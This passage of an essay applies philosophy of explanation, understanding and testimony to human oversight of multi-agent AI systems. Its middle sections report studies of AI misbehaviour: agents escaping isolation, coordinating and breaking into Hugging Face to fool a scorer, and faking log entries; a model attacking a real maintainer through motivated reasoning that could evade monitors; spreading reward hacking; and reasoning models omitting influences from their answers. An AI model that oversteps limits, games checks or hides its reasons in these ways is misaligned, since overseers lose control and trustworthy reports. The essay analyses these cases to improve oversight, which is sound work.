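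Few useful models would pass the exact test. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the equatorial Pacific to two coarse variables. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño, the unusual warming of the ocean there. The model's predictions are only roughly right, but they still help explain what causes what. The refund overseer could likewise accept an error of up to four percentage points for some purposes if she knew about it.

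*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) cites work in which Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to explain neural networks. They replaced part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a different input, then checked whether the output changed as a simpler model predicted. An engineer could try something similar on the refund operation by swapping two teams' instructions.

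The variables of a good simple model do not always correspond to separate groups of variables in the detailed one. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples to Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that they always do under minor technical conditions. The two-way test still applies, but an overseer with a correct model might be unable to match one of its variables to a particular group of agents.

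### Can a false model give understanding?

When half the teams are at 1 and half at 5, a model that puts every team at 3 is false of all 100 of them. Many scientific models are false in this way. The ideal gas law is

PV = nRT

where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. It describes a gas whose molecules have no size and don't interact. No such gas exists, but physicists use the law to understand real ones.

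Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is factive, meaning that it requires truth, as knowledge does. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin argues that understanding can't consist only of true beliefs, at least when someone understands a whole subject. Science gives people understanding through models that simplify and distort. Angela Potochnik also denies that understanding requires truth. She thinks simplified models help people see causal patterns that a more faithful description would bury in detail.

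Michael Strevens argues that a model can safely misrepresent something that makes no difference to the outcome, and that the falsehood helps to show that it doesn't matter. A physicist may assume that gas molecules never collide, because their collisions don't affect how pressure varies with volume. By the same reasoning, the overseer whose teams refuse 5 + 3s can pretend that every team is at the average, because the spread makes no difference to overall refusals. With 5 + s², the spread does affect overall refusals, so Strevens couldn't defend the pretence in this way.

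Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, thinks scientific understanding requires truth, but that false models can still help people reach it. On his account, the ideal gas law is a tool for finding out true things about real gases, such as how pressure depends on volume under certain conditions. The law itself isn't part of what a physicist understands about them. Spagnesi recognizes that producing true explanations isn't enough to make a model scientific, because an unreliable astrological model might produce them by luck. He argues that a model is scientific because scientists use it as a standard. For example, they compare real gases with the ideal one and learn from the differences.

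The overseer can use her false model like this too. Suppose she knows that each team's refusal rate is 5 + s² percent, where s is its strictness setting, and that the settings range from 1 to 5 and average 3. If every team were at the average, the refusal rate would be 14%, but the dashboard shows 18%. The extra four points must come from the variance in the settings. Four is the largest variance possible here, and it occurs only when half the teams are at 1 and half are at 5. Her model is wrong about every team, but she has used it to work out which settings are in use and how many teams use each.

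Elgin could count the false model as part of what the overseer understands, whereas Spagnesi would count only what she learned from it. For oversight, it matters more whether she knows the model is false. If she believed every team was at 3, she might look for a fault in the refusal figures and never ask what the teams were doing.

### What a dashboard can leave out

A dashboard can safely omit a detail if changing that detail while the displayed figures stay the same wouldn't affect the outcome the overseer is responsible for. This is Woodward's conditional irrelevance applied to her job. The company therefore has to decide what she is responsible for before it can decide what to show her.

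If each team refuses 5 + 3s percent of claims, where s is its strictness, and all teams have equal workloads, average strictness is enough to forecast the cost of refunds. It isn't enough to judge fairness. If half the teams have a strictness of 1 and half have a strictness of 5, the overall refusal rate is 14%, the same as if every team were at 3, but a customer whose claim goes to a strict team is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one whose claim goes to a lenient team. An overseer responsible for equal treatment therefore needs to see how strictness varies across teams, or at least the refusal rates of the strictest and most lenient teams.

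The dashboard may also distort some things, for example by rounding figures or by treating all teams as average when it forecasts refusals. The company should tell her how large the resulting error could be and which changes the forecast covers. "Valid only if all teams follow the same rule" would be a more useful warning than a general reminder that the model is approximate. The dashboard should not misrepresent what her own actions would do. An incorrect arrow from second review to refusals would look like a small error on the screen but could have serious consequences.

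Sometimes the right model is simple except for one detailed part. Woodward expects this in psychology, where facts about the brain may still matter after we have taken someone's thoughts and feelings into account. An overseer might normally use four variables and add a fifth for a team that has started to behave oddly. To do this, she needs to be able to look up individual teams, even if she rarely does.

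Unlike physicists, a company can also change the system so that a simple model fits it. If it stops team leads from altering the refund rule, the variance stays at zero and average strictness is enough both for forecasting and for checking that teams apply the same rule. But then a team lead can no longer relax the rule for a batch of claims that deserves it. A company that wants to keep that flexibility has to give its overseer a more complicated model.

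## Explaining agents by their reasons and testing the explanations

A team lead that is free to relax the refund rule might record that it approved 40 late claims because a storm had delayed the post. That explanation gives a reason, which an equation such as R = 5 + 3T cannot express. People usually explain each other's actions by reasons, and overseers will do the same with AI agents, since agents also work from instructions and goals. But a reason can make an action look sensible without having caused it, so overseers need to be able to test reasons as well as find them.

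### Seeing the situation as the agent saw it

The English philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that human history differs from the history of rocks because it involves thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a historian can describe from the outside how a person's thoughts depend on one another, but can also "re-enact" those thoughts by thinking them through again. For instance, to understand why a general gave up a hill, the historian would work through the general's problem, using only the information the general had, until retreat seemed the right choice.

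Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, argued that outsiders may be unable even to describe an action correctly without the participants' concepts. An activity that looks like prayer in another culture may be related to prayer but have a different purpose. To understand a medieval knight's prayers, we might have to learn what he meant by honour, duty and salvation, and how he connected them.

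Positivist critics doubted that this method is reliable, because people easily project their own concerns onto others. Reliving events in imagination also doesn't guarantee an explanation, they argued, since even someone who lived through the events may be unable to explain them. Critical theorists object that people often can't see what drives their own behaviour, such as a motive they don't acknowledge or the power that others have over them. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that nobody can leave their own outlook and adopt someone else's, though the two can partly merge. Jürgen Habermas proposed alternating between the participant's view and a view of the surrounding structure.

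These philosophers wrote about people, but part of their method carries over to AI agents. An engineer can read the exact text that a case agent was working from when it refused a claim, whereas no historian has such a complete record of what a general knew. She can then ask what that text gave the agent reason to do, without assuming that the agent experiences anything. The part of the tradition that concerns what it is like to be someone carries over less easily. If she explains a run of careless refusals by imagining how tired she would be after 100 claims, she is projecting her own experience onto the agent.

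### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way to use words such as "believes" and "wants" without settling whether a system has experiences. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from how its program works. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then look for a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He thinks that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably in many situations, the system really has beliefs and desires.

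Critics find Dennett's account of belief too generous, since it would allow even a thermostat to believe that the room is cold. An overseer can leave that dispute open. If she says in Dennett's sense that a case agent believes a claim is fraudulent, she is predicting how the agent will treat the claim, and she can check that prediction.

The intentional stance has two weaknesses that matter more to her. First, it assumes that the system acts sensibly given its goals. It fails when the chess program has a bug, and the player then has to think about how the program works. Second, different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A case agent that refuses doubtful claims might be trying to save money, to follow the rule or to satisfy whoever checks its work. She could watch it for a month without finding out which. The goals would lead to different decisions only in unusual cases, such as an expensive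 claim that the rule allows and nobody will check.

### Which reason made the difference

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright described a common pattern in explanations of action, which he called the practical syllogism. Someone intends to bring about a result and thinks she can't do so without a certain action, so she sets about doing it. In the refund operation, the top agent intends to meet a higher cost target and calculates that it can't do so without a stricter rule, so it orders one. This explanation adds to the equation T = 1 + 2C by suggesting that the agent would have left the rule unchanged if it had known a cheaper way to save money.

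Von Wright denied that such explanations are causal. He thought that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that we can't establish what someone intended without also establishing what she did. Winch and others gave similar arguments. Donald Davidson answered such arguments in 1963 by saying that whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. Davidson also pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. It is hard to explain the difference unless the reason she acted on was a cause of her action.

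Von Wright also assumed that causal explanations need general laws, and no law connects a type of intention with a type of action. Raatikainen answers in *Explanation and Understanding Revisited* that Woodward's theory of causation doesn't require laws. Suppose a king declares war because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that a neighbouring country plans to invade. His belief is a cause of the declaration if an intervention that removed the belief would have kept him from declaring war. On this reading, a reason explains an action only if changing the reason would have changed the action.

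An engineer can apply the same test to case agents. Suppose they give "no receipt" as the reason for refusing 100 claims. She copies the claims, adds a valid receipt to each and runs them again under the same rule. If the agents approve 90 of them, the missing receipts made the difference in most cases. If they approve only ten, something else caused most of the refusals, even if "no receipt" looked like a sensible reason in the log.

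The test can go wrong in two ways. First, a claim may have no receipt and also be a year late. The agent will then refuse it even after a receipt is added, although the missing receipt was a good reason to refuse. As with any back-up cause, the engineer would first have to remove the lateness, here by correcting the date. Second, adding a receipt changes the evidence but not necessarily the agent's beliefs. If the agent overlooks the new receipt, the result doesn't show what it would have done had it believed there was one.

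### The motives of 1,200 agents

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents should have worked in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked.

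The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the prescribed way. An obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce them. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

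This explanation resembles the one about the king, since the attack makes sense only given a false belief. The investigators also needed something like Winch's advice, because the agents had their own vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer in a way they expected the scorer to penalise. Other agents urged poisoned agents to risk their own tasks in experiments, arguing that they had no score left to lose. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

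An agent with that name sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. So some of these agents had formed a hierarchy that no person had designed and no organisation chart would have shown.

Critics of perspective-taking could find support here too. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in hiding their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. A person planning a fraud would be unlikely to leave a written account of it for the auditor, so an investigator who imagined herself in the agents' place would have expected more secrecy. The agents could also be wrong about their own part in events. The one that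 started the message board apparently thought the others had discovered messaging on their own, when its own messages had prompted them, so it would probably have given the wrong answer if someone had asked how the board grew.

Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so they gave most of the reading to other AI agents. These analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's report didn't make the deception clear. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. This is a risk of re-enactment, because an analyst who adopts a group's viewpoint can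 mistake the group's approval for permission.

The investigation mainly produced understanding-why, and a partial picture of how the board worked as a system. A log of actions would have recorded the break-in but not the mistaken belief about the scorer. The log would also not have been fully reliable, because agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

However, nobody could test the explanation by changing the belief. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't question it or run it again with a note saying that no scorer would read the transcripts. If the explanation is right, many agents given that note would have submitted their answers and stopped. That seems likely, but the agents were also generally inclined to help their "peers", and some might have joined the attack for that reason anyway.

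### An incident replayed with the facts made clear

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to run such a test after an incident of its own in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, and had left the model's access to the real internet on. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by someone with no connection to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

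The model wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise, which would have made the attack acceptable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether the attack depended on this reason. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the connection was to the live internet and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 copies of the model with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, 225 runs in all, in a simulation with no internet access. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

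With about four clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section stating that the maintainer was out of scope and ordering the model not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model attacked just as often when it said the maintainer was real. If its answers show what it believed, then it didn't attack because it thought he was simulated. But the clarifications, like the receipts added to the refund claims, changed only the evidence. The model may have relied on a different belief while it worked than the one it gave when asked.

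Another result supports a less flattering explanation. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned the model after every turn, and it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. In 18 of the 25 runs, an AI classifier judged that what the model had learned in the meantime counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the new information supported a link in only one run.

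Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which it reached whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and found no clearly invalid ones for thinking he was real. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was in fact 2026. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. It made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain this.

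If they are right, the model's drive to finish the task produced both the attack and the belief that excused it, so correcting the belief would not prevent the attack. Such reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. In a similar incident during Anthropic's testing, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

An investigator who relied on questioning would have concluded that a few clarifications made Mythos 5 safe. The result also depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and behaviour. Reading the models' reasoning wasn't enough either, because those that attacked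 mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs, depending on the model.

The replay gave the researchers a small part of a dependency model. They learned that, in this situation, facts about the victim made no difference to the AI's behaviour, but an explicit prohibition changed it a lot. This is useful even though they can't yet explain why only the prohibition had an effect.

They also built 100 other simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. The last two look equally safe from their behaviour but gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. If those were their real reasons, GPT-5.5 might attack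 once the obstacles were gone.

Nobody tested this by removing the obstacles. The newer Anthropic models also often suspected that the scenario was a test of their conduct, which could instead explain Opus 5.5's behavior. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

### Changing the label on a cheat

The METR and AISI investigations each started from a particular incident. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead created the same situation thousands of times, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and predictions in advance.

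Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete and not to use tricks to pass the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team members cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it.

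Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison alone doesn't prove that the cheat spread, since a problem that tempts one agent may tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted records and messages and changed one feature at a time. These are some of the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

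| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat appears in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| The cheater recommends the cheat in the team chat | 64% | 63% |
| An honest agent warns against an unlabelled cheat in the chat | 64% | 21% |
| An honest agent's note appears in the record beside an accepted cheat | 96% | 93% |

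The starting rates differ because the rows come from different experiments. A warning in the chat was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat and 20% copied an unlabelled one.

Agents often wrote that they copied code because it had been accepted. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that varied the label, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour. Agents copied identical code far more often when it was marked "accepted" in the record than when it was marked "rejected", so acceptance passes the interventionist test for being a reason.

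Permission wasn't the agents' only reason for cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that the cheat also showed them a method that worked, when all correct code had failed. An ordinary log of submissions and labels would have recorded the cheating, but not whether agents cheated because it seemed permitted or because it worked. Questioning the agents might have revealed only the permission, since they often cited it.

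Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, agents saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that gap may have causes other than the neighbours' influence, because the planted agent was the only one Vaid assigned to cheat.

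On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In Woodward's terms, the relationship between seeing a cheat and cheating isn't invariant when the model changes.

These experiments come closer to objectual understanding than the two incident investigations do, because they show what cheating in a team depends on across a range of conditions. They don't explain any particular incident, so if the refund overseer found case agents marking unreviewed claims as reviewed, she couldn't conclude from Vaid's results that the agents had copied one another. But she could start with Vaid's recommendation that a system accept work only after it passes a hidden check. She could introduce such a check for half the teams and see whether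 false reviews became rarer there.

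## Whether understanding can come from reports, tools and other people

An overseer who tries hidden checks on half her teams will probably learn the result from a report. She can't read 100,000 decisions a day, so she relies on summaries that agents write for the level above them and on an AI assistant that answers questions about their records. Philosophers call it testimony when people learn something by being told it. Most agree that testimony can give people knowledge, but they disagree about whether it can give understanding.

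### The case against learning by being told

In Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict on a matter that only an eyewitness could know about. He denies that the jurors have *episteme*, which could mean either knowledge or understanding. If it means knowledge, his claim is hard to accept. Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, points out that if the claim were true, a witness couldn't pass on what she knows by describing it. Nobody else could even know that she knew it, because anyone who knew that she knew a man was robbed could infer that he was robbed.

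A claim by Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, avoids this problem. He says a pupil can learn from a teacher that certain statements prove a theorem, but seeing how they hang together is "something one can only do for oneself". Inference doesn't provide understanding as it does knowledge. If the overseer knows that the engineer understands how the cost target raised refusals, she can infer that it did, but she may still not see how.

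Linda Zagzebski agrees that nobody can give understanding to another person directly. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions that produce it and hope the student acquires it. Alison Hills holds a similar view because she thinks understanding requires certain abilities. Hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook, and an expert's advice usually works only when the learner also practises. Alexander Nehamas adds that a teacher can state a rule for getting from one piece of knowledge to the next, but can't give the student the ability to apply it.

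### Why telling sometimes works

Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, thinks philosophers reached this conclusion by considering too many difficult subjects, such as quantum mechanics. He was once waiting at Paddington Station in London when he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late. Likewise, if someone asks a colleague why he is late, "Traffic" is usually a good enough answer.

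Grimm grants that the passengers may have gained very little understanding, but he holds that a little understanding is still understanding, just as a mild case of flu is still flu. They could at least rule out a strike or faulty equipment. Xingming Hu gives this reply some support by arguing that anyone who knows the cause of an event has at least a rudimentary understanding of why it happened. If so, people who can learn a cause from testimony can also gain some understanding from it.

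"Traffic" works because the listener already knows about roads and cars. Grimm compares learning from testimony to receiving a corkscrew in pieces, since the listener always has something to put together. This is true even of plain knowledge, since someone who hears that phonemes can take variant allophones learns nothing unless she knows what those words mean. Grimm agrees with Burnyeat that nobody can see a connection for someone else, but he thinks a well-prepared listener can see it as soon as she hears the missing fact.

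Ken Boyd defends a similar view in *Testifying Understanding* (2015). Some things are easy for almost anyone to understand, and others only for people with the right background. A boxer who has fought right-handed opponents for years may need only a sentence of advice to understand how to beat a left-hander, while a beginner would have to practise. Boyd doesn't claim that people can learn a large, complex subject this way.

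The same sentence can therefore help two overseers to different degrees. From "The company raised the cost target on Monday," the colleague who knows how the refund operation works and missed only that change can work out the rest. A new overseer learns one fact from it. Short reports work well for keeping an experienced overseer up to date but poorly for training a new one. Even a true report can mislead the experienced overseer if an engineer has retrained the agents without telling him, because he will interpret it based on how they used to work.

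Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, challenges the argument from abilities. He thinks people can explain climate change because they understand it, so the ability results from the understanding and isn't part of it. He also denies that every ability takes practice. For example, the chef Jacques Pépin teaches cooks that when they touch thumb and index finger together and press the muscle below the thumb, it feels like rare meat. Someone who has just heard this can correctly judge whether a steak is rare the first time they try.

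The steak example shows that being told something can give a person a simple ability if they already have the necessary skills, but not that it can give an overseer the ability to diagnose a new fault among 1,111 agents. If she lacks that ability, it makes little practical difference whether the ability is part of understanding or a result of it.

Hazlett is more convincing when he distinguishes explaining from simply telling someone that one thing happened because of another. An explanation may include comparisons, and the listener can ask questions and raise objections. An overseer who can question the engineer for ten minutes is therefore in a much better position than one who reads "cost target" in a log.

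An AI assistant can answer questions too, but people disagree about whether AI systems understand anything. A case in Malfatti's *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019) suggests that the overseer doesn't have to settle this question. Lilith, a science teacher, privately denies that people are changing the climate. Her school asks her to teach the subject, so she studies the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains them well. Malfatti argues that such a speaker can give her listeners an understanding of something she doesn't understand herself, provided she understands the theory she is teaching.

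By the same reasoning, an assistant could help an overseer understand the refund operation if it can draw the right conclusions from an accurate model of the operation. The model's accuracy matters at least as much as the assistant's skill. Lilith worked from reliable reports, but an assistant that worked from the misleading formula R = 32 − 0.6E could give an equally clear but wrong explanation of why more second review would reduce refusals.

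### Reports that are right by accident

An overseer can also get a correct explanation by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who can correctly answer any question about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. Most history books on the subject might be wrong, and she might have read an accurate one by chance. Kvanvig thinks she would then lack knowledge, because her beliefs would be true only by accident, but would still understand the Comanche's dominance.

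Duncan Pritchard thinks that whether someone can gain understanding from a report that is true by luck depends on the kind of luck. Suppose a man whose house has burned down asks someone in a fire officer's uniform for the cause. The stranger is actually on his way to a costume party, but he guesses faulty wiring and happens to be right. Pritchard says that the man neither knows nor understands why his house burned down. Now suppose the man asks a real fire officer, who tells him the cause, but everyone else nearby in uniform is a partygoer who would have misled him. Pritchard thinks the man now understands why his house burned down, but still doesn't know why, because he could easily have asked the wrong person. Philosophers call this second kind of luck environmental, and often call the first Gettier-style luck, after Edmund Gettier.

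Both kinds of luck could affect the overseer's reports. A summarising agent might lose access to the records, guess that the higher cost target had tightened the refund rule, and be right. Or nine out of ten summarising agents might lose access and guess wrongly, while the overseer happens to open the report from the tenth. Kvanvig could say that the overseer understands the rise in refusals in both cases, but Pritchard would say that she understands it only in the second.

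Either way, she has the correct explanation and can act on it. The luck matters when she relies on the same source again. If she picks one of the ten reports at random each week and only one is accurate, her chance of choosing correctly four weeks in a row is one in 10,000. A lucky guess and a careful finding may use the same words, so she has to check the records behind a report to tell which it is.

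### What summaries lose

A fact in a case agent's records reaches the overseer through three summaries, which the team lead, the manager and the top agent write. Suppose that each summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that the detail reaches her is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so about 51% of such details survive. A fourth summary would reduce this to 41%. For 90% of details to get through three summaries, each would have to keep about 96.5% of them.

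An explanation is less likely than a single fact to reach the overseer intact. To choose a good remedy, she may need to know that the target led to a stricter rule, that the stricter rule increased refusals, and that second review made no difference. If each detail reaches her or gets lost independently of the others, she has an 88% chance of receiving at least one but only a 13% chance of receiving all three. She will usually know that something has changed but have too little information to understand why.

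The assumption of independence is doubtful, because agents that run on the same language model may tend to leave out the same things. Suppose 80% of details are routine, and each summary keeps 95% of the routine details it receives but only 20% of the unusual ones. The first summary still keeps 80% of all details. After three summaries, about 69% of all details survive, compared with 51% under independence, but fewer than 1% of the unusual ones do.

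Widespread problems are more likely to reach the overseer. If one case agent under each of the ten managers records the same fault, at least one manager will almost certainly mention it, and the overseer will hear about it unless the top agent leaves it out. Her chance of hearing about it is then about 80%, compared with 51% for a fault that only one case agent records. These figures are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own, for example by adding known details to some case records and counting how many reach the overseer.

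### Asking the records directly

An assistant that reads the case agents' records replaces three summaries with one. If it also keeps 80% of the relevant details, the overseer could receive 80% of them instead of 51%, but only if she asks the right questions. If she has a 50% chance of asking about any given detail, questioning alone gives her 40% of the details. Questioning does better than the summaries only if that chance is above 64%. Using both the summaries and questioning, she would learn about 71% of the details, or more if the summaries suggest what to ask.

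She can't learn from the records why an agent refused a claim if the agent left out the real reason. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out their working, or thinking text, before they give the answer that users see. Young gave the models 498 exam questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a clue to how a grader would mark the answer. A keyword search suggested that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking texts but in only 28.6% of their answers.

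*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The thinking text and the answer diverged in 55.4% of them. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

An overseer who asks case agents for their reasons gets answers similar to those in this experiment. If Young's figures held for refund claims, and an assistant passed on 80% of what it read, she would learn about an improper influence 70% of the time from the thinking texts and 23% of the time from the agents' answers. It would be much better for the assistant to read the thinking texts.

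Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. But answers are much shorter than thinking texts and leave out most of their content, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the models are hiding something. The 87.5% may also be too high, because a model can mention a hint in a long thinking text without admitting that it made a difference. Evaluations in 2025 had found much lower rates of acknowledgment, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found that a model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. A company therefore can't assume that a larger model will report its reasons more faithfully, and has to test the one it uses.

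The assistant can make mistakes of its own, as METR's AI analysts did when they adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. It should link each answer to the records it used, so that the overseer can check some of the answers. If one answer in ten misreports its source, checking 20 answers at random gives her an 88% chance of finding at least one error. Links help less when the assistant reports that it found nothing, so if it answers that no case agent mentioned the new rule, she should ask how many records it searched.

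### Understanding with a tool

The assistant could also run a simulation of the refund operation and tell the overseer what would happen if she changed the rule. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that in such a case the person and the tool understand together. As in Ylikoski's earlier account, they judge understanding by the answers to what-if questions, so it doesn't matter how much of the work happens in someone's head.

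Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters on a checkerboard represent two groups of families, and a family moves to a random empty square if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even if families only want to avoid being in a minority of less than a third, each move can prompt others until the board is highly segregated. People can't reliably work this out in their heads, or say how the result would change with larger neighbourhoods, but someone with the model can. They conclude that it is the "model-modeler pair" that understands.

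By this standard, an overseer with an accurate simulator understands the refund operation, or at least she and the simulator together do, because she can enter any setting of the rule and read off the refusal rate. But a passer-by could do the same, so if only the pair's answers matter, the company could replace her with anyone able to use the simulator.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski partly answer this by distinguishing understanding with a model from understanding the model itself. Someone who understands the model can adapt it to new situations and judge which parts matter most when she applies it to the world. Schelling's model, for example, might leave out housing agencies, which can affect where real families live. Similarly, a good overseer would notice that her simulator has no setting for a product recall, while the passer-by would just read out its forecast. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also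 suggest comparing what people can work out with and without a tool, and checking whether the tool makes them overestimate their abilities.

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, explain why it helps to consider a person separately from their tools. In their example, Bob is bad at recognising safe driving, but he has an excellent record because he follows the prompts of his car's safety system. We can treat Bob and the system as a single subject that understands safe driving, but this hides how much Bob depends on the system, which would matter if it failed.

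Zhang and colleagues also note that judgements about understanding depend on who makes them. Someone who can't tell English from French might watch an AI model handle French and conclude that it understands English. Similarly, an overseer who knows little about refunds can't reliably judge whether her simulator is right.

Other critics question whether understanding consists in giving correct answers. *Understanding With Models* (Verreault-Julien 2019) treats Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account as a way of evaluating understanding, not as an account of what it is. Hazlett's claim that abilities result from understanding supports this reading. The pair's correct answers would then be evidence that someone understands the operation, but that person might be the engineer who built the simulator.

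### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Relying on colleagues raises the same question as relying on tools. In a 1985 article on epistemic dependence (reliance on other people for what one knows), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have carried out or checked all the work. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

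It is harder to accept that someone can understand something by relying on other people than that she can know it that way. A physicist can take a colleague's word for a measurement, but if Burnyeat is right, she can't rely on the colleague to see for her how the measurement supports the result. On a summative view, a group understands something only if enough of its members do. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski reject this view for science. They think scientific understanding consists of a community's collective ability to reason about the things it studies and to manipulate them.

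Suppose the finance director knows only that T = 1 + 2C, and the engineer knows only that R = 5 + 3T. Someone asks what would happen to refusals if the cost target fell from 2 to 1. Neither could answer alone, but the director can work out that the rule would drop to 3, and the engineer can then work out that refusals would be 14%. If the engineer retrains the agents so that R = 5 + 2T, together they will correctly answer 11%, even if the director never hears about the retraining.

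Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could say that these two people understand together how the target affects refusals. Zagzebski might disagree, since she thinks a person's own mind has to do the work of understanding. But even on the more generous view, the two must know whom to ask and pass on what they know, because two employees who never spoke to each other couldn't answer the question even if they had the right information between them.

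A group like this may still fail to ask the question. The finance director doesn't know that the rule affects refusals, so he has no reason to consult the engineer before he raises the target. To prevent this, an overseer needs to know that the target and refusals are connected, but she doesn't need to know either equation.

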